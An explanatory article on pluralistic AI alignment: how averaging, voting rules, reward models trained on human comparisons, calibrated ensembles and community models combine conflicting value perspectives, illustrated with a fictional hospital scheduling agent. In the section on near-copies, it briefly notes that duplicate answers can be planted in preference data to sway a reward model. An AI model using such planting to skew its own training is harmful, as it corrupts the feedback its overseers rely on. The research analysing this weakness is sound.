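# Combining several value perspectives in one AI decision: averaging, aggregation rules, bargaining and deliberation

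## Several perspectives, one action

An artificial intelligence (AI) system often acts for more than one party. A hospital's scheduling software serves patients, doctors and administrators, and a chatbot answers people of every political and religious outlook. When these parties disagree about what is good, the system still has to act, so somebody has to choose how to combine their evaluations into one decision. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values, call this problem pluralistic alignment. Social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures, is much older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces it to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who disagreed about how to count votes. According to the entry, the theory's central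 results apply not only to human voters but also to a single decision-maker's several criteria and to conflicting rankings of values.

A *perspective* is a source of evaluations that counts in the decision, whether a person, a group, an institutional role or a moral theory. People dispute which sources should count. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) distinguishes people who build, deploy, regulate or use a system from people it only affects, such as a patient on a waiting list who never uses the scheduling software. LaCroix expects the most serious failures where the two groups consist of different people.

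### The hospital's freed appointments

A fictional hospital, with invented numbers, will serve as an illustration. Its three roles come from Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, who imagine a patient with worsening chronic pain asking a scheduling assistant whether to wait six weeks for a specialist. In the hospital the decision is a standing policy, where theirs was advice to one person. Patients cancel, early appointments come free, and a scheduling agent offers them to people further down the waiting list. The agent needs one policy for choosing whom to call:

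- Policy A calls the patient at the highest clinical risk first.
- Policy B has two tiers. Patients above a set level of risk come first, and the agent orders everyone else by what waiting costs them.
- Policy C calls those for whom waiting costs most, for instance in lost wages or months of pain.

The clinical role is responsible for considering patient safety, the patient advocacy role for considering the burdens on patients, and the institutional role for considering the fair use of limited capacity. Each role scores the policies from 0 to 10.

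| Perspective | Weight | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical role | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Patient advocacy | 3 | 1 | 5 | 10 | C, B, A |
| Institution | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 | B, A, C |

The whole table is a *profile*, which lists how each perspective ranks or scores the options and how much weight each perspective has. Each of the three policies is at least one perspective's first choice.

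A *ranking* records only the order of the options, while a *score* also records the strength of each preference. In the clinical role's scores, B is 4 points below A, and C is 6 points below B. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 would produce the same ranking but hardly distinguish A from B. Rankings are easier to collect, but they give a decision procedure little information, and Arrow's theorem sets a hard limit on what any rule can achieve with rankings alone.

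Scores from different perspectives are hard to compare. The clinical role's loss of 4 points between A and B may not be as large as the institution's loss of 4 points between B and C. Kenneth Arrow, the economist behind the theorem, thought that such comparisons between persons had no meaning. On a less strict view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out formally, each person's scores do measure that person's gains and losses, but on a private scale, so multiplying all of one person's scores by ten would change nothing real. Adding scores across perspectives requires a common unit, and finding out which perspective fares worst requires a common level, so that a 5 from one is as good as a 5 from another. The hospital example assumes both, but in a real hospital somebody would have to defend those assumptions.

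A *weight* sets how much a perspective counts. It can be based on how many people the perspective covers, the knowledge behind it, its authority, or, for a moral theory, how likely one thinks it is to be right. There is a mathematical argument for weighting by stakes, since in a vote between two options, total benefit is greatest when each voter's weight is proportional to what that voter stands to gain or lose. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, observe that planners in healthcare and other kinds of scheduling often choose weights informally and then treat them as fixed, although the right weights may differ between stakeholders and change with a clinic's working conditions. In the fictional hospital, the three perspectives' weights add up to 9, and any two together outweigh the third.

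### Errors of fact and conflicts of value

Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a patient will get worse within six weeks. One of them is wrong, and after six weeks we will know which. Condorcet's jury theorem gives a good reason to settle disagreements of this kind by majority vote. If each judge has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the judges err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any single judge, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. Three judges who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority verdict about 65% of the time, and eleven such judges do so about 75% of the time. The result depends heavily on both conditions. If the judges do worse than a coin toss, adding more of them makes the majority less reliable, and if they all copy one opinion leader, the majority is only as reliable as that leader.

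The clinical role and the patient advocate could agree on every such forecast and still rank A and C in opposite orders. They differ over how much a month of pain and lost wages should count against a smaller chance of serious harm, and no later event will prove either of them mistaken. The jury theorem does not apply here because it requires a fact that votes can get right or wrong. Some philosophers nevertheless believe that moral questions have true answers. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that AI designers should not wait for those answers, and that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection while still holding different moral beliefs. Gabriel adds that data about what people choose or believe cannot settle what a system ought to do, because people may be mistaken about that.

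Real disputes mix disagreement about facts with disagreement about values. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) describes disputes that agreement on the facts would not end, because people also disagree about which facts matter and how. This mixture makes it harder to collect human judgments as data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label noise, where an annotator makes a mistake, from preference ambiguity, where one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it too long. Standard statistical tools tend to miss this distinction. According to *NUTMEG* (2025), existing models of annotator competence treat the consensus as correct and disagreement as error, so they risk discarding a minority's valid judgments.

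One way to tell which kind of disagreement a set of ratings contains is to combine statistics with interviews, as *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) does. Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session and then independently rated 360 AI-generated answers to fictional mental-health messages on eight five-point scales. Agreement was poor on all eight. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. Agreement was lowest on whether an answer made the limits of an AI adviser clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 on this scale, including 163 of the 170 that the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4.

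Careless rating would produce differences in both directions, but the differences here lean one way. A rater who had misunderstood the scale could also produce this pattern, so the argument depends heavily on the interviews. The strict psychiatrist gave high marks only to answers that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. The lenient one thought it enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Both positions are defensible, and a compromise mark of 3 would express neither. Jafari and colleagues present the result as proof that such conflicts exist. Three raters are too few to show how common they are, and some of the remaining variation is surely ordinary error.

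A second test comes from HateXplain, a collection of online posts whose annotators labelled each post and highlighted the words that justified the label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values (2026)* examines posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. Most pairs of annotators who chose different labels highlighted substantially the same words, and some highlighted exactly the same ones. Simple misreading is therefore unlikely to explain their disagreement, but the overlap doesn't show whether they differed in their values or only in how they understood the word "hateful".

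### Models trained on human comparisons, and systems of several agents

Judgments like these shape today's language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Annotators read a prompt with two candidate answers and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a learned function that gives each answer y a number r(y), so that the gaps between the numbers match the annotators' choices. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y to another answer z is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))). If the rewards are equal, people are evenly split, and if y's reward is 2 higher, about 88 people in 100 prefer y. Finally, a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for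 moving too far from the original model. Specialists call the language model in this last step the *policy*, meaning the probabilities with which it gives each possible answer.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the procedure: each annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. The third assumption suits errors of fact. But if 60 of 100 annotators prefer y to z, the formula on its own puts the gap at about 0.4, whether the other 40 misread the answers or wanted something different. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) concludes that training on judgments from diverse people is already a form of preference aggregation, and not a transparent one. Developers have since moved towards feedback from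 AI systems and simpler methods that optimise directly on preference data, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rewards for answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and rewards from rubrics, which are written criteria that a language model judges one by one before the results are combined into a single number. Program-checked rewards avoid value conflict only on tasks with checkable answers, and whoever writes a rubric still has to decide how much each criterion counts.

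Developers can also instruct several copies of a language model to each take up a different perspective. An *agent* is a model that alternates between reasoning and acting and can call on tools such as a search engine. A *multi-agent system* divides the work among agents with narrower roles. Boresta and colleagues describe designs in which a coordinator hands out subtasks, the agents talk to one another directly, or the agents follow a fixed protocol. In structured deliberation, agents with different viewpoints criticise and revise one another's positions over several rounds. Ratto and colleagues want a role to include more than a character description in a prompt. It should also specify obligations, permitted kinds of evidence, limits of authority, and conditions under which the agent must defer or call in a human. Even with all of these, an agent instructed to speak for patients may misjudge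 what actual patients want, and only a comparison with actual patients could reveal that.

### Five responses

A designer facing the hospital's profile can respond in five broad ways. *Output averaging* blends the perspectives into one score, label or answer by taking a mean or pooling their data, without an explicit decision rule. *Output diversification* shows several views, or samples among them, and leaves open how to resolve the conflict. An *aggregation rule* is a stated function that takes a profile and returns a choice, a ranking or a lottery over the options. *Bargaining* picks the option that best improves on the disagreement point, which is the outcome for each perspective if there is no agreement. *Deliberation* is an exchange of reasons between the perspectives that may change their positions. It ends through a closure rule, such as a vote, an arbiter's ruling or referral to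 a human.

These categories overlap. A weighted average becomes an aggregation rule once somebody states it openly and commits the system to the option with the highest total, and a deliberation that ends with a vote needs an aggregation rule for that vote. Even within a category, the choice of method can affect the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three candidates in which three well-known voting methods each elect a different winner from the same ballots.

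A chatbot can often leave the matter open. If the patient with chronic pain asks it for advice, it can set out the cautious view, the financial one and the hospital's, and the patient will decide. The scheduling agent has to choose, because a free appointment at nine on Tuesday can go to only one person. The agent could follow policy A one week and policy C the next, but somebody would have to fix the proportions, and each appointment would still go to one patient. Leaving the appointment unfilled is also an outcome, and a poor one for everyone on the list. Ratto and colleagues have systems like this in mind, which call tools and act over many steps, when they ask for coordination among perspectives rather than more varied outputs.

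## Averaging perspectives into one score

A system can average the numbers people recommend, average the scores they give each option, or train one reward model on everyone's comparisons, so that the averaging happens in training. Given the same set of views, these methods can pick different options.

Recommendations are the riskiest thing to average. Suppose one role in the hospital wants a patient seen tomorrow, in case the symptoms get worse, while another wants to wait four weeks for test results. The mean of 1 day and 28 days is about two weeks, which may be a bad date for both roles, because the patient will have spent two weeks at risk and the doctor still won't have the results. Averaging the roles' scores for each date avoids this mistake. If the first role scores tomorrow, two weeks and four weeks at 10, 3 and 0, and the second scores them at 2, 1 and 10, the means are 6, 2 and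 5, so tomorrow wins and two weeks comes last.

Averaging the roles' favourite numbers is safe only when each role's satisfaction declines gradually on both sides of its favourite. If satisfaction declines with the square of the distance, at the same rate for every role, the mean gives the highest total satisfaction.

### The weighted sum and its units

A weighted sum multiplies each perspective's score for an option by that perspective's weight and adds the results. For policy A in the hospital, this gives 4 × 10 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 5 = 53. Policy B gets 51 and policy C gets 34, so the agent would adopt A and call the patients at the highest clinical risk first.

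Now suppose the clinical role scores generously, so that a 10 from it represents the same benefit as an 8 from the others. We multiply its scores by 0.8 to convert them to the common unit, and B wins by 46.2 to 45.

| Scores used | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 53 | 51 | 34 |
| Clinical scores multiplied by 0.8 | 45 | 46.2 | 34 |
| Every role's scores stretched to run from 0 to 10 | 55 | 57.3 | 30 |

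Multiplying the clinical role's scores by any factor between 0.3 and 0.875 makes B win, even though the role still prefers A to B and B to C in the same proportions. Multiplying them by 0.8 has the same effect as cutting the role's weight from 4 to 3.2. The parties therefore can't meaningfully debate whether the role deserves a weight of 4 until they agree on what a point is worth. By contrast, if the institution added 3 to all its scores, every policy would gain 6 and the order would stay the same.

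One remedy is to stretch each role's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 10, as in the last row of the table. B wins again, mainly because the institution scored the policies only between 2 and 6, and stretching gives it more influence. But this remedy assumes that every role has the same amount at stake, and the institution may have used a narrow range because it cares less about the choice. The stretched scores also depend on which options are included. If the hospital rules out C, each role's two remaining scores become 10 and 0, and the sum becomes a weighted majority vote, which B wins by 50 to 40. Philosophers who weight moral theories by their probability and maximise what they call expected choiceworthiness face the same problem of units.

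### Reward models and the Borda rule

Annotators who only pick the better of two answers don't have to agree on units, but pooling their choices still amounts to a voting rule. A Bradley–Terry reward model that can give each answer any number ranks the answers by their *Borda score*, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof and trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Suppose there is one prompt with a finite list of answers, annotators compare every pair equally often, and we know the exact share P(y, z) of them who prefer y to z.

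1. Write d for the reward gap r(y) − r(z) and σ(d) for 1/(1 + e^(−d)), the share that the model predicts will prefer y. Training minimises a loss, which for this pair is −P(y, z) log σ(d) − (1 − P(y, z)) log(1 − σ(d)).
2. The derivative of this loss with respect to d is σ(d) − P(y, z), the predicted share minus the actual share.
3. At the minimum, changing r(y) alone cannot reduce the total loss. The derivatives for y against all its rivals must therefore add up to zero, so the sum of the predicted shares σ(r(y) − r(z)) equals the sum of the actual shares P(y, z).
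4. Add ½ to both sides, for a tie between y and itself. The left side is now f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over every answer on the list. This function is the same for all answers, and it increases with t.
5. The right side is larger for answers with higher Borda scores. Because f is increasing, an answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

In the hospital example, the nine units of weight can represent nine annotators. Ranking by Borda score then gives the same order as Borda's original points system, with 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each third. Policy B gets 4 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 11 points, A gets 10 and C gets 6. The fitted rewards are about 0.77 for B, 0.62 for A and 0 for C. B wins even though A has the highest weighted sum, because comparisons don't record the strength of each preference. The clinical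 role scores A 4 points above B and the institution scores B only 1 point above A, but a vote from either counts the same.

Borda scores favour options that most people find acceptable over options that some strongly support and others strongly oppose, which suits a hospital looking for a compromise. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that, for a chatbot, the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

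The next training step can magnify a narrow lead. In the idealised case, the trained model's probability of producing an answer is proportional to the original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β controls how far training may move the model. With β at 10, B's lead of 0.15 over A multiplies the odds of B against A by about 4.7, although the nine annotators split 5 to 4.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model, so they record a 5–4 split as if all nine annotators had agreed. Every P(y, z) is then 0 or 1, and the sum of actual shares in step 3 is the number of pairwise contests that an answer wins. The Copeland rule ranks options by this number. With such labels, the best-fitting rewards can grow without limit, so the fit needs a small penalty on large rewards. The argument still holds with the penalty. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*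 (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the penalty only adds a multiple of r(y) to the left side, which still increases with r(y). In the hospital, B beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3, so B also wins under the Copeland rule, with two victories to A's one.

### Near-copies

The two rules can give different results when the list contains near-copies. Suppose we add A2, a version of policy A with a slightly clumsier way of breaking ties, and all nine annotators rank it just below A. With four options, a first place earns 3 points. A now gets 19 points, B 16, A2 10 and C 9, so A wins. Each annotator still ranks A, B and C in the same order as before, but A gains 9 points because all nine prefer it to A2, while B gains only 5 because five prefer it to A2.

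The Copeland rule still picks B here, with three pairwise wins, although copies can change its result too when majority preferences form a cycle. Copies do not cause this problem for the weighted sum of scores, as long as the roles do not rescale their scores when a new option appears. A stays at 53 and B at 51 whatever A2 scores.

The flip depends on every annotator noticing the clumsier tie-breaking. If they split evenly between A and A2, A would gain only 4.5 points and B would still win. A comparison counts even the slightest preference as a full win, so a trivial difference that all the annotators notice can outweigh a serious one they disagree about.

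Near-copies are common in the data for language models, because a model asked for several answers often gives the same one in different words. Procaccia and colleagues give the example of two answers that are identical except that one adjective is replaced by a synonym. They point out that duplicates can enter a dataset by accident, or someone can plant them to influence the result. They prove that standard reward learning is not robust to such additions, even with perfectly representative data. In their case study, language models took the place of annotators and judged answers to a single prompt, with and without extra near-copies. The copies changed the standard reward model significantly more than they changed a repaired version.

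The repair weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer on the list. Answers in a crowded region share that region's weight, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with these weights, adding a sufficiently close copy of an answer barely changes the rewards. Their proof requires preferences to vary smoothly with distance, so that people split almost evenly between near-identical answers. The hospital's annotators don't meet this condition. If A and A2 share the weight that A had alone, A still wins about 62% of its weighted comparisons and B wins 57%, so the repair does not put B back ahead of A.

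Somebody also has to choose the distance measure. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" may be close on one measure and far apart on another. The same question arises for the hospital's policies. If policy B's risk threshold were so high that hardly any patient reached it, B would practically be policy C, and no formula determines at what threshold the two become different options. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the repair replaces the task of finding duplicates with that of specifying which answers count as close.

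### Reward models that overrule everyone

So far, we have assumed that the reward model can give each answer any reward, independently of the others. But real reward models have to score answers that no annotator has seen, so they compute the reward from features of the answer. Changing the model to raise one answer's reward therefore also changes the rewards of other answers. Theorists mostly study the simplest case, a *linear* reward, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. This is roughly equivalent to training only the last layer of a reward model.

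Even this mild restriction can rule out a compromise. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three answers at 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A linear reward either rises or falls along the line, so the middle answer can never come first. The same could easily happen with the hospital's policies. If the only feature is how much a policy favours clinical risk, with C at 0, B at 1 and A at 2, the best-fitting reward rises by about 0.3 per step. A therefore comes first, even though B wins under both Borda and Copeland.

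*Unanimity*, also called Pareto optimality, requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the first gets the higher reward. Unrestricted Bradley–Terry learning satisfies this because Borda does. But Luise Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that linear rewards can violate it when learned with the Bradley–Terry loss or a broad class of other losses. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the original proof but say that it can be corrected without affecting the result.

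In a numerical version of the counterexample, three answers, a, b and c, have two features each, with values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). One voter values the sum of the features, so she scores the answers 3, 2 and 0. The other dislikes the first feature and is indifferent to the second, so he scores them −2, −1 and 0, which reverses her ranking. If she has two thirds of the weight, the best-fitting linear reward is about 0.47 times the first feature, with a coefficient of zero on the second. The counterexample then adds a near-copy of each answer, with the copy of c at (−0.01, 0.02). Both voters prefer this copy to c by 0.01. But the copies hardly change the fit, so the reward model gives the copy about −0.005 and c 0, ranking c above an answer that both voters prefer.

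The training procedure fails to return the majority's ranking of all six answers, even though a linear reward can represent that ranking, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. The failure therefore doesn't come from the linear form being too crude to express the right order.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why training can reverse a unanimous preference. When two voters disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction raises the loss because it strongly contradicts one of them. Disagreement therefore limits how large the coefficients can be. Within that limit, training prioritizes the comparisons that reduce the loss most, which are frequent or between very different answers. A unanimous preference between two nearly identical answers barely affects the loss, so the fit can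 get it backwards. They show that the same reversal can happen with a single voter if one limits the coefficients directly.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two units up and limits on the size of their parameters. Their polynomial counterexample needs d(d + 1) + 2 answers for degree d, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A flexible enough model can fit any particular short list of answers correctly. With three answers that do not lie on one line, for instance, even a linear reward respects unanimity, provided the fit has a finite solution. But a chatbot's possible answers are practically unlimited, and no list of comparisons covers them.

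These are existence proofs, so they don't show how often a trained reward model overrules a unanimous preference. Thousands of annotators rarely all agree anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because one answer could then get a higher reward than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic. The same concern applies to the hospital, which has only three roles.

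Researchers have proposed two ways to reduce such errors. One, by Hollender and Kraiczy, is to change the data. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the comparisons point equally in all directions of the feature space and the distance between the two answers is the same in every comparison. The rewards can still contradict a consistent majority. No natural dataset meets these conditions, so they present the result as a reason to study how developers select and weight comparisons. The other proposal, by Nasipuri and colleagues, is to change how the reward is fitted. They let each answer's reward deviate from the linear formula, then minimise both the deviations and the number of unanimous or majority preferences that the linear part gets wrong. On a real dataset with separate labels for each annotator, the resulting linear reward had 16.12% fewer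 violations than one fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss. That is a modest gain, and the figure combines both kinds of violation, so it doesn't show how many involved unanimous preferences.

### Strength of preference

Even a perfect fit to the comparisons can miss what people care about most. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators value answer y more than z by 1 unit, and the other 30 value z more than y by 5 units. If they all choose with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, y wins about 51.4% of the comparisons. It would win just as often if all 100 annotators preferred it by 0.055 units. The two populations produce the same comparison data, even though y is worse than z by an average of 0.8 units in the first and better by 0.055 in the second.

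Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two annotators, two answers and unlimited data, no algorithm can always recover the annotators' mean reward, and the error can be arbitrarily large. The result assumes that the algorithm sees only pooled comparisons, without knowing who made which. Halpern and colleagues describe research on richer data, including two comparisons from each person and the time a person takes to answer, which can indicate how strongly they feel. Under suitable conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people the population contains. The worst-case loss of total benefit from missing information is called distortion, and it provides one argument for randomised rules such as maximal lotteries.

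### When averaging is sound

The case for averaging is strongest when disagreement comes from random error. If 25 doctors independently estimate a patient's risk on a ten-point scale and each typically errs by 2 points, their mean typically errs by 0.4. Similarly, when all the comparisons used to fit a reward model come from a single underlying reward plus Bradley–Terry noise, the fitted reward converges to the true one as the comparisons accumulate. Averaging is also easy to implement. People find it easier to choose between two answers than to rank many, and developers end up with one model and one number per answer, without needing to know who the annotators were or which group they belonged to. An explicit weighted sum also preserves any unanimous preference, as long as all the weights are positive.

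Some experimental evidence also favours pooled data over majority voting. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged a language model's answers to gender-related prompts on five scales, including toxicity and helpfulness. On average, about three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement in one of five ways each time. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the models' outputs from 0 to 1.

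| Training labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Mean rating, rounded to the nearest category | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's label | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting. This isn't evidence against averaging, because the models trained on every rating still pooled all the judgments in one set of parameters, which is a form of output averaging. The plain mean did almost as well, and the methods that discarded information did worst.

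The methods also differed in how much data they kept. Keeping every rating gave about three labels per answer, while the other methods gave at most one, and requiring full agreement kept only about 15% of the answers. This could explain much of the poor result for full agreement, but not why the mean did better than the majority vote, since both gave each answer one label. With about three raters per answer and five possible ratings, the majority vote must often have produced ties. The researchers broke these at random, so some of the majority vote's disadvantage may be noise.

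Low toxicity is also a goal that one outside judge can score for everyone. In a check of 50 answers, the automatic judge agreed with two human experts about 85% of the time. The experiment did not measure whether people in the minority liked the trained models better, so it supports averaging as a way of getting a clear signal from noisy ratings but provides little evidence about fairness between groups.

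Ali and colleagues also found that results depend on who supplies the ratings. Men had about 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. The hospital's profile states its weights of 4, 3 and 2 openly, so anyone can dispute them, whereas a group's weight in a pooled dataset is the number of ratings it supplied.

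## Showing or sampling many views

Averaging reduces a disagreement to one number or one answer. A designer can instead keep the perspectives separate, either by showing several at once or by letting different ones answer at different times. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this, and later researchers have largely adopted its names for them.

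### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

A model has *Overton pluralism* if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may also exclude answers for other reasons, such as safety. A model has *steerable pluralism* if it can faithfully represent a requested perspective, and *distributional pluralism* if it gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

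Suppose someone asks a chatbot how the hospital should fill its freed appointments. An Overton answer sets out the case for each of the three policies. A steerable chatbot defends policy C if the user asks it to speak for patients. A distributional chatbot that takes the three roles as its population recommends A in four of nine conversations, B in two and C in three.

Each mode depends on an earlier choice. An Overton model needs a boundary for which views are reasonable, and if the boundary is too wide, the model presents poorly supported views as equal to well-supported ones. Developers of a steerable model must decide which perspectives users may request, and a broad label such as a nationality can produce stereotypes. A distributional model needs a reference population, and a chatbot with users all over the world has no obvious one. A distributional model will also repeat a harmful opinion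 often if many people in the reference population hold it.

### Combining community models

One system that supports all three modes comes from Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*. They trained six small language models on news and social media from the political left, centre and right, so that each model would speak for one community. A larger, general-purpose model then uses the small models' comments on a question in one of three ways:

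- For an Overton answer, it summarises all six comments in one response.
- For a steerable answer, it picks the comment that best reflects the requested perspective and bases its response on that comment.
- For a distributional answer, it works out the probability of each possible answer once for every comment, then takes a weighted average of the probabilities. The weights could be the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States.

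The last method also takes an average, but of how often the model gives each answer, so the model still gives a minority's answer some of the time. If one community would answer yes 90% of the time and another 20%, a model that weights them equally answers yes 55% of the time and no 45%.

In tests with six general-purpose models, the system's answers covered 68.5% more of the relevant values on average. In one steerability test, models had to judge whether a given value supports an action, opposes it or could go either way. ChatGPT's accuracy, averaged over the three verdicts, was 68.7% with the community models and 55.5% with the best alternative. When ChatGPT had to predict the most common survey answer in an American demographic group, its accuracy rose less, from 53.1% to 56.4%. Just telling a model to reflect diverse values did not reliably help and often produced a rigid "on one hand,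 on the other" reply. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current ones.

Adding a community model takes few resources, so a gap is easy to fill once somebody notices it. But no choice of weights can represent a perspective that has no model. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, also warn that under equal weights, replacing one community model with two similar ones increases that community's influence although nobody's opinion has changed. Near-copies of an answer distort the results of the Borda rule in much the same way.

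### Preference collapse

Standard training reduces the variety in a single model's answers, even when its training data contains many views. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer y to answer z, so that the fitted reward gap is about 0.4, and the original model gives the two answers equally often. Training multiplies the odds of y against z by 1.5 to the power β, where β again controls how far training may move the model. With β at 1, the trained model gives y 60% of the time, matching the annotators. With β at 5 it gives y 88% of the time, and with β at 10 it gives y 98% of the time, so the 40 annotators who preferred z hardly ever see it.

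Researchers call this loss of variety *preference collapse*. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) treat it as the extreme case of a bias in the standard training objective, and propose a different penalty term to make the model's answers match the annotators' preferences. Even a low β gives the right proportions only if the original model is balanced. If that model gives z 80% of the time, training with β at 1 raises y to only 27%.

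Feng and colleagues saw a related pattern in moral dilemmas. In ambiguous cases, where the target was an even split between two actions, models with alignment training favoured one action too strongly. Models without it didn't favour the right action strongly enough in cases that had a clear answer. Using the community models reduced both errors and cut the overall distance from the targets by an average of 16.1% compared with the strongest alternative.

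### Calibrated ensembles of reward models

A developer can also use several reward models instead of softening the training of one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose an *ensemble*, a small set of reward models whose weights add up to 1. For any two answers, each model's full weight counts toward the one it scores higher. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if the total weight for an answer always equals the share of annotators who prefer it. When annotators split 60–40, a single reward model gives one answer a weight of 1, so its error is at least 0.4. Two reward models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 match the split exactly if the first scores the majority's answer higher and the second scores the other answer higher.

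The training proceeds in rounds and doesn't require any information about who the annotators are:

1. Train a first reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each answer, not on the majority's verdict.
2. Calculate how far the ensemble's weights are from the observed share on each pair.
3. Train another reward model to fit these remaining errors.
4. Add it to the ensemble, recalculate all the weights and go back to step 2.

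Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in the worst case, but an approximately calibrated one can be small. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. They also prove that one can remove reward models with extreme views without losing much calibration.

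They tested the procedure with up to eight reward models on four datasets, one of which contained scores from models instead of human judgments. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four had a lower error than any single all-or-nothing reward model could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six. This comparison is fairly generous to the ensembles, because a Bradley–Terry model can also express a 60–40 split if its reward gap is read as a probability. The stronger argument for the ensemble is that it yields several language models, one for each reward, so variety can survive even strong optimisation. They did not train those language models but approximated them by having each reward model rank 100 answers to the same prompt, and the rankings differed.

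In the hospital, three reward models that copy the roles' rankings, with weights of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, are perfectly calibrated. The models that rank A above B have a total weight of 4/9. The total is 6/9 for A above C and also 6/9 for B above C. But a different ensemble gives the same three figures, with weights of 1/9 on the ranking A, B, C, 5/9 on B, A, C and 3/9 on C, A, B. If the system picks a reward model at random by weight and follows its first choice, it chooses B two times in nine with the first ensemble and five times in nine with the second. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons cannot show how many people rank an answer first. That would require richer data, such as full rankings.

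### How well models do on each mode

The best evidence on Overton pluralism comes from *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,208 people, representative of the United States, to rate how well eight language models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views, then grouped the participants by opinion. A model's score is the share of opinion groups that rated its answer above a threshold of 4, averaged over the questions. The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, so on average their answers left well over half of the groups without adequate representation. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, though newer models may do better.

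*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports from the same research that models with higher coverage tended to be rated less politically neutral. The correlation was moderate, but it suggests that a bland answer can avoid taking sides and still leave out what the sides believe.

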